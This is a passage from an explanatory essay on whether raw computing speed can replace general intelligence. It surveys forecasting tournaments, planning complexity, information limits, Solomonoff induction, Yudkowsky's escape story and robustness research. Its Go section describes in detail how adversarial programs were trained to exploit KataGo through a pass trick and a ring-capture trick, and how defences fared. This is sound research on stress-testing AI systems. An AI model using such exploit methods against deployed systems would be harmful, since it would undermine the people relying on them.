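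Lehman and colleagues contrast this approach with evolution. In the late 1980s zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks, and thrived there although evolution had never directly prepared them for the place. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on the future, and those that fail die out. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up this argument and concludes that adaptation needs both optimisation, which handles problems with a clear objective, and an open-ended search for novelty, which produces solutions, and even objectives, that the original problem did not contain.

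Lehman and colleagues describe evolution as a search that used extreme amounts of computation and no prior knowledge of its problems, and they suggest that machine learning may need more search of that kind. But evolution tests variations in the real world over many generations, and most lineages die out. A fast computer can generate new approaches quickly, but it can test them quickly only in a simulation that somebody has already specified.

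### Calculating for the worst case

The claim that calculation needs a probability for every state is too strong. As the delivery robot did at the porter's two doors, a program can choose the action whose worst expected result is best:

$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]$$

Here $P$ is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker cannot rule out.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* shows how to keep the calculation manageable. An expected value is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so if each probability lies within a range, the worst case is always at a corner, where every probability is at one end of its range. The program can therefore store only the corners that matter. Twenty independent ranges have about a million corners, so speed helps with larger problems. So far the method covers only decisions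 with a limited number of outcomes and no lasting effect on the agent's situation, not continuous environments or long sequences of decisions.

A worst-case rule still depends on the set $P$. If the set leaves out teenagers who ride on delivery robots, the rule gives no protection against them. If it includes every conceivable disaster, every action has an equally terrible worst case and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Lehman and colleagues similarly object that in research on safe reinforcement learning, the experimenter decides what counts as a risk and which environments the agent should prepare for. An agent can add new states to its list, as in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, but only after becoming aware of them.

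Reserve fuel, by contrast, helps with a closed runway, a storm or a sick passenger even if nobody listed those events in advance. Carrying it is a sensible policy for a large world and requires hardly any calculation. A computer can follow that policy as easily as a pilot can.

### Simple rules on fast machines

In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer proposes programming computers with human rules of thumb, an idea that goes back to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. He does not claim that computers must fail under uncertainty. One such rule flags vulnerable banks with up to three questions. A bank gets a red flag if its capital is below 4.1% of its total assets, if its market value is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets, or if its loans exceed 1.4 times its deposits. Otherwise it gets a green flag. In *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and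 the other flu researchers add a rule for flu that copies the latest trend instead of the latest level.

The success of such rules is therefore evidence against using complex methods in some environments, but not against using machines. A fast computer could run the simple rule alongside a thousand complicated models and use whichever had predicted best recently. That would work well when conditions drift slowly, as with the lift, but badly when a change makes the recent record misleading.

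Simple rules fail in those conditions too. Gigerenzer tells of a turkey that grows more confident each day that the farmer will feed it, until the day the farmer kills it. A rule that assumes today will be like yesterday fails in the same way. The flu rule recovers within a week or so of an outbreak, which is soon enough for tracking doctor visits but not when the first error is fatal.

### Models with a broad education

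The arithmetic of bias and variance worked well for ten weights and twenty lift journeys, but it applies less directly to a language model trained on much of what people have written about lifts, epidemics and most other things. Asked to forecast next week's flu, the model can look up the latest figure, read about an unusual outbreak and, in response, use the latest figure as its forecast. Lehman and colleagues concede that very broad training and the ability of large networks to generalise produce a wide range of useful behaviour, even though the training assumes a fixed world. They also accept that many everyday situations may not require robustness to the unforeseen.

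Lehman and colleagues also worry that a new situation may resemble familiar ones in misleading ways. If an unknown mushroom combines the features of several edible species, a network that generalises from known examples will tend to classify it as edible, although the prudent choice is to leave it alone. A language model's training text includes that advice and much else about coping with an uncertain future. The researchers leave open whether a model can become more robust by learning from such text.

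Broad training also goes out of date. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a research synthesis by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, which tests how well language models predict news events. As the models' training data aged, their accuracy fell over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Letting the models retrieve recent articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

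### People and machines as forecasters

The case against speed also depends on people being better at handling uncertainty, and the evidence for that is mixed. Lehman and colleagues themselves doubt that humans have found ideal principles for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined predictions made in 2022 about subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, experts in those fields did about as well overall as "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

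In forecasting tournaments, people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus regularly matches a team of its best human forecasters against a team of bots, programs that forecast automatically, usually using language models. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the human team, where zero means a draw. The figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

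| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for summer 2026 was 0.935, so the result gives no reason to think the professionals were better. The implied margin of error is roughly six points either way, so a real gap in either direction is possible. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

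The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test the institute runs. Half of the questions are about future values of existing data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on those, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

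Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone and seldom revised their predictions, although superforecasters do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its method for extending the old human results to new questions becomes less reliable with time. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus matches, which use fresh forecasts from a human team.

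Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. In an earlier test on ForecastBench, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the human benchmark does not clearly beat the market price either.

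### What speed contributes to a forecast

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports a change of mind, mainly because of the models' speed. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. A language model can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. For one question, an AI system from the company Preseen read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. De Neufville works with Preseen and has an interest in the technology, but the tournament results fit this account.

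If de Neufville is right, some of what looks like a special human ability to handle uncertainty is a shortcut for slow thinkers, and speed can replace it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* modestly supports this view. In autumn 2025, prize-winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with about 7 times for the others. The calls covered research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. However, across the first four seasons the choice of model mattered most, and better prompts alone could not raise a weaker model to the level of the best.

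Adding more forecasters also helped only up to a point. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, far worse than the team of ten.

### What a forecasting question leaves out

Forecasting questions leave out events that nobody anticipated. Before forecasters see a question, someone has noticed that an event might happen, written down the possible answers, set a date and decided how to settle disputes. In Savage's terms, the question writer supplies the list $S$, so the forecaster only has to supply the probabilities $p(s)$.

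Many forecasting questions hardly test judgement under genuine uncertainty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that a question about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record came from the market half of ForecastBench, although climate records supply most of the answer. It adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and standard data series. A machine can do well on these by treating them as what Knight called measurable risk.

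If people and machines can regularly assign useful probabilities to one-off political events, then Friedman was at least partly right that we can treat such events like other risks. Machines now forecast these events about as well as skilled people, which undermines the claim that judgement about unique events requires a human mind.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers that contest more or less over and asks how far the success extends to less conventional questions. One example is a conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such a forecast is more useful for decisions but harder to score, because only one of the two election results will happen. But the person asking has already thought of the crash. A tournament could test how well forecasters anticipate such events themselves by asking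 them to name the events that will matter in two years, and later counting the important ones they missed.

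## What can no amount of computation supply?

An event may surprise forecasters because they had too little time to think, too little evidence, or assumptions that made the event look impossible. A faster computer directly helps only with the lack of time, and on some problems it barely helps with that.

### Planning with incomplete information

Suppose the delivery robot knows how often each door in a building jams, but not which doors are stuck now. It has to keep a probability for each possible state of the building and update these probabilities as it looks around. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. A full plan specifies what the robot will do after every possible series of observations, so the number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are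 about 2 billion plans for five steps and about $10^{308}$ for ten.

A good program does not list them all, but probably no shortcut always works. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning of this kind over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size $n$ (like $n^2$ or $n^3$, not $2^n$). A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If the best method takes time proportional to $2^n$, a computer a thousand times faster can add only about ten to $n$ in the same time, much as extra speed let Deep Blue search only a few plies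 deeper.

Planning is much easier when the robot can see the state of every door, and planning time then grows only polynomially. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that even this version of the problem probably cannot fully use a huge number of processors, because some steps must wait for the results of others.

Planning with incomplete information becomes undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no program can give the right answer in finite time in every case. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani et al., 2003) proves this for a broad range of such problems, including whether any plan exceeds a given chance of success. A program can check plans in order of length and will eventually find a good enough one if it exists. If none exists, the program may search for ever, and no method can always detect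 that the search is hopeless. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of the field, traces the difficulty to the robot's uncertainty about which state the building is in. The building has a finite number of states, but there are infinitely many ways to distribute probability over them.

These results may matter little on typical problems, because a class of problems counts as hard if it contains some hard cases, even if most are easy. The robot can also settle for a nearly optimal plan. With discounting, rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so the robot can ignore them and avoid the undecidable problem. Finding a nearly optimal plan can still take a lot of computation. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a plan within a constant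 factor of the best. This result also concerns the worst case. If twenty doors jam independently, for example, the building has about a million possible states, but the robot only needs to track twenty probabilities.

People face the same limits. Nobody has shown that brains can solve PSPACE-complete problems quickly, so these results alone give no reason to think that general intelligence can solve problems that speed can't. An intelligent agent may do better by noticing structure, such as the independence of the doors, that makes a hard problem easy.

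### Information that the data lack

Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the data a program receives, and $R$ whatever the program computes from the data. Then

$$I(W;R) \le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds because the program has no contact with $W$ except through $D$. titotal (2023), in *could a superintelligence deduce*, gives the example of taking a picture in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on. A 400-megapixel camera then reveals little more than the crude camera of a Game Boy, and no later processing of the image will help.

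Computation can still make information usable. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them may take an enormous amount of work. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics already settle the truth of every theorem, so mathematicians need no further observations. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on AI and scientific discovery, reports that AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. That kind of success is little evidence of how AI would do on problems where the data are missing.

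Suppose the robot gets through a crowded lobby without help on 50% of mornings, and an engineer suspects that a politer recorded message would raise this to 55%. The engineer accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). The number of mornings required is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

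where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. If each trial takes a day and the trials must run in sequence, the experiment lasts more than two years. A computer a thousand times faster would save a fraction of a second in analysing the results and would still have to wait over two years for them.

Each morning's success or failure is one bit of data, but if the engineer starts out thinking the true rate is equally likely to be 50% or 55%, it provides less than 0.002 bits of information about which is right. Detecting half as large an improvement, to 52.5%, would take four times as many mornings.

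### Getting by with fewer observations

The simplest way for the engineer to shorten the two-year wait is to check the evidence every morning and stop as soon as it is strong enough. With similar error rates, such a test ends on average after about 490 trials if the true rate is 55%, and after about 290 if it is 50%. Recording how many seconds the robot takes to cross the lobby, instead of just whether it succeeds, might reduce the number of trials further.

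Running the trials in parallel saves more time. With 780 robots in 780 similar lobbies, the experiment takes one morning, but the engineer needs more robots and lobbies, not more processors. The method also fails if each trial depends on the result of the one before, or if people have to get used to the message before it works.

A simulator could run 780 mornings in a second, but only after someone has specified how people in a lobby react to a polite robot, which is what the engineer wants to find out. If the specification is wrong, a faster simulator gives a more precise answer that is still wrong. Simulation works much better when the designers understand the parts and want to know how they behave together, as with a robot's motors, wheels and load on a steep ramp.

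Prior knowledge can reduce the number of observations needed more than anything else can. If the engineer already knew that the message either makes no difference or raises the success rate to 90%, about a dozen trials would be enough. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that searches for whatever short program best compresses its data, guided by patterns its designers built in. One version recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. It needs little data because it searches only certain kinds of equation and favors simple ones.

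### Where assumptions come from

More computation cannot supply a program's starting assumptions. Suppose three facts determine whether a door is open: whether it is raining, whether it is a weekend and whether the usual porter is on duty. The facts can combine in eight ways, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for the door. After the program has observed the door under seven of the combinations, two rules remain, one in which the door is open in the eighth case and one in which it is closed. Averaged over all 256 rules, every method of predicting the eighth case is right exactly half the time, however much computation it uses.

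The computer scientist David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready, under the name "no-free-lunch theorems". Methods can still differ in how well they work in practice, because the theorems average over every conceivable rule with equal weight, and most of those rules are patternless, while the real world plainly has patterns. A person or a computer can do better than chance by assuming the right kind of pattern, but that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the data it is meant to interpret.

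张 reports an experiment in which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. Newton assumed that one law covers everything. Probably nothing in the model's training made it favour a single law, in which case more speed alone would not have helped.

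Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what a very general assumption would look like. Savage's theory needs a full list of possible worlds, and Solomonoff's list includes every world that a computer program could generate. Each program $p$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, so simpler programs count for more. The weight of a series of observations $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

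and the predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. If the observations so far are 01010101, a 10-bit program that repeats "01" for ever outweighs a 25-bit program that prints those eight digits and then stays at 1 by a factor of $2^{15}$, or about 33,000.

This method learns from little data. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long and the method always predicts the next bit backed by more total weight. The weights of all the programs initially add up to at most 1, and the true program's weight is $2^{-1000}$. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the method can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the observations continue.

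No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next bit and no general procedure can identify them all. Even if that problem were solved, someone would still have to choose a programming language, which affects the length of each program and therefore its weight. With enough data this choice stops mattering, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length. When data is scarce, the choice can determine the predictions, since changing the language can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of $10^{30}$ if the translator is 100 bits long.

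### Levin's universal search

The strongest formal case for speed is a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It works on any problem with a verifier, such as factoring a number or proving a theorem. Levin's universal search runs every possible program at once, gives a program of length $\ell$ a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computer's time, and sends each output to the verifier. If some program produces a correct answer and the verifier confirms it within $t$ steps, the search succeeds within roughly

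$$2^{\ell} \times t$$

steps. The factor $2^{\ell}$ depends on the program, not on the size of the problem. On large enough problems, then, blind search is as fast as the best method anyone could ever invent, apart from a constant factor, and nobody has to invent the method. Wherever a verifier exists, speed can in principle replace intelligence completely.

In practice the constant factor is enormous. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, it is about $10^{30}$. A computer that executes $10^{18}$ steps a second would need 40,000 years for each step that the best program takes. A computer a thousand times faster could find a program only ten bits longer in the same time. Knowledge that removes 40 bits from what the search has to find helps as much as a trillionfold increase in speed. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) dates Jürgen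 Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver to 2002. The solver tries to use such knowledge by building new programs out of ones that solved earlier problems.

Levin search also depends on being able to check answers quickly. When the only way to check a candidate is to try it in the lobby, each check takes a morning.

### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary, argues that these limits leave far more room for fast thinkers than people suppose. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. After ten years of study, researchers have two main theories left, that the pattern is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells change according to fixed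 rules). A second picture then arrives that fits only the first theory and lets them work out tentative laws of motion. The third, another ten years later, forces a major correction, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The alien senders turn out to be fairly unintelligent beings who live far more slowly than people and are running our universe as a simulation. Like the prisoner in Vinge's locked house, humanity uses its extra time to escape. The escape takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

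Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts a limit, since one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But four million bits are in principle enough to pick out one hypothesis from $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$, and a program for general relativity might take only a few thousand bits.

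The people in the story have advantages besides speed. They are cleverer than real people, and they start with advanced mathematics and long experience of a universe that obeys laws. They can also test their theories without new data by showing students the first 32 rows of a picture and seeing how well their models predict the other 224.

titotal, a computational physicist, grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and that they can accelerate. After that, each frame adds less. A video of two falling apples even seems to count against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because the apples don't visibly move together. At half a metre apart, two 100-gram apples would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because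 of an arithmetical slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory only by building a delicate balance with a 160 kg ball and shielding it from the wind.

The data would also fit other explanations. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is steadily accelerating. For any two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$, the odds after seeing data $D$ are

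$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

If general relativity and Newton's theory predict the same video, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Astronomers told the two theories apart using tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse. titotal adds that the apple and grass in the essay's illustrations are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory.

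titotal interprets Yudkowsky as saying that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, which is stronger than having it under consideration. The weaker claim is more plausible. Einstein's own route to the theory began with the thought that steady acceleration feels just like gravity, so titotal's spaceship is a good starting point for a fast thinker with enough mathematics. Computation can therefore produce the hypothesis, but choosing it over its rivals takes observations that a webcam cannot make.

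### Can machines make Einstein's leap?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations, and that large language models are structurally incapable of the leap to new axioms. The shortage of data partly supports Yudkowsky, because it means a thinker with the right assumptions could discover a lot from very little evidence. If language models cannot do the same, the reason is something other than the information limit.

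Early attempts to test them have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model only on data from before 1900 and described to it several phenomena that led to modern physics. 张 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but usually just imitated the language of old physics texts. Another team's model, supposedly limited to pre-1930 knowledge, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so later material had evidently leaked into its training data. The failure of Hla's specially trained model is also weak evidence about the best systems.

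Models do better when they can run experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. AI agents proposed hypotheses, tested them with simulated instruments and had up to 24 hours to submit a theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in a world about cause and effect. Neither found more than three of the five laws in the ecology, physics or genetics world. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws. Still, scores had risen sharply in six months, which is evidence against a structural inability to discover anything new. Because the instruments were software, the agents did not face the delays of physical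 experiments, which can take years.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) base a research programme on the need for observations. Silver led the work on AlphaZero and Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", so neither is biased against computation. They argue that AI has nearly used up the high-quality human-written text, and that imitating people cannot produce discoveries that no person has made. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might explain it in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past those ideas by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton write that without such tests, even a very sophisticated agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

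Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continually over months or years, act on the world directly and take their rewards from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. The user's satisfaction would adjust how the agent combines these signals, so its goal could change too. The agent would also build a model of how the world responds to its actions, use it to plan, and correct it whenever a prediction failed. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones, but they expect agents that learn this way to do so.

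"Welcome to the Era of Experience" takes its main example of recent success from a closed task, proving theorems in formal mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A computer ten times faster could have produced them in about a tenth of the time. The health assistant that the paper also describes has no such checker, so it has to wait to see how its user sleeps, however fast its computer is.

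Sutton now doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises an interview in which Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have founded Oak Lab to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. A human brain uses roughly the same power. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's separate company, Ineffable Intelligence, is worth $5 billion and plans to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

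Silver and Sutton themselves point out that learning from physical experience can't go faster than the world responds, and that even a drug designed with AI needs trials that nobody can complete overnight. At one trial a day, a health assistant with a single user would need about 270,000 years to match AlphaProof's 100 million proofs. With a million users it would need a little over three months, which is too short to show what a change of diet does after a year.

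## Do superhuman specialists cope when the rules or opponents change?

Speed is most likely to substitute for general intelligence in board games and video games, because a program practising in a simulator never has to wait for the real world to respond. These games also make it easy to test whether a program still plays well after a change, because an experimenter can replace one rule or one opponent and keep everything else the same.

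### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo.

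Each of these opponents played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not inspect its weights. Because it began by playing randomly, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

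The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the opponent end the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

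They trained a second opponent against this patched version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this opponent, which plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

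Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from records of these games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone, human or machine. Other players have since used the same trick against several leading Go programs.

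### More search against the same trick

A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines while searching for a move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Wang and colleagues tested whether even more visits would protect it from the second opponent, which used only 600 per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
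| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The opponent's score fell from 97.3% in the first row to 72% in the last, which on the Elo scale means its lead shrank from about 620 points to about 160. KataGo's search doubled about eleven times between those rows, so each doubling reduced the lead by roughly 40 points. At that rate, KataGo would need another sixteenfold increase to win half its games against an opponent that loses to amateurs. Ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so that increase would mean spending most of a day on each move. The estimate is rough, because with only 50 games the opponent's true win rate in the last row could be from about 58% to 84%.

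A small change in training worked much better. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the same opponent lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. That version was also newer and larger, but training on the trick evidently helped more than searching 300,000 times as many positions.

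The protection did not last. Wang and colleagues gave their opponent about 50% more training, this time against the improved KataGo. The opponent then used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 100,000 visits, the opponent won 7 of 40 games.

### Later defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing practice from hand-picked positions, which by then included several newer attacks. A freshly trained opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Another opponent had beaten the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits per move with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because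 Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. More search worked better against a new attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but never more than about 4% at 4,096. Extra speed therefore helped KataGo much more with one weakness than with the other.

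The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the old design had caused the problem, the transformer should have recognised the rings. Instead, it lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, again at 65,536 visits. A mixture of the two designs may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that their mixed network reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and other defences have also worked against known attacks.

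Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself never faces a strategy that it would not use. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites a related argument by Zhou and Riis that self-play can produce "champions" that are not "experts", meaning programs that beat strong opponents without learning the underlying structure that perfect play requires.

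KataGo is still strong at ordinary Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. After losing the first game badly, Shin switched to an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin needed a two-stone advantage in normal play, whereas Pelrine, using the trick, could give an older version of KataGo a nine-stone advantage.

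### Easier versions of Atari games

KataGo's opponents were looking for its weaknesses, but changes that aren't designed to exploit weaknesses can also badly hurt an agent's performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Most of their changes made the games easier. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In *Kangaroo*, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

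The researchers tested several standard kinds of agent that had learned by trial and error. Each agent had practised on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes apiece. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it replaced the maze. The agents' scores fell sharply in most games.

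The clearest explanation comes from the table-tennis game *Pong*. The computer-controlled paddle normally moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can tell where the ball is by watching the paddle. When the researchers made that paddle stand still as the ball travelled towards the agent, the agent lost its cue. Common methods for showing what a network responds to had missed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. More practice at the original game would not remove this shortcut, because the shortcut works perfectly there.

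An agent called IMPALA, which has a larger network, did better. Its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, but across a wider set of altered games its average stayed above that of human experts. This gives some support to the view that an agent with a large enough advantage can stay ahead even when changes lower its performance. But the experts' scores came from the original games, and experts would probably do better in the easier versions. Agents given a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels coped well with changes of colour, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed.

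The comparison favours people because they had years of experience with roads, balls and other games, and could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered version, while the agents' networks were frozen. The experiment therefore measures how well a skill transfers without further learning, not how quickly an agent could recover with more training.

### Rules that change without warning

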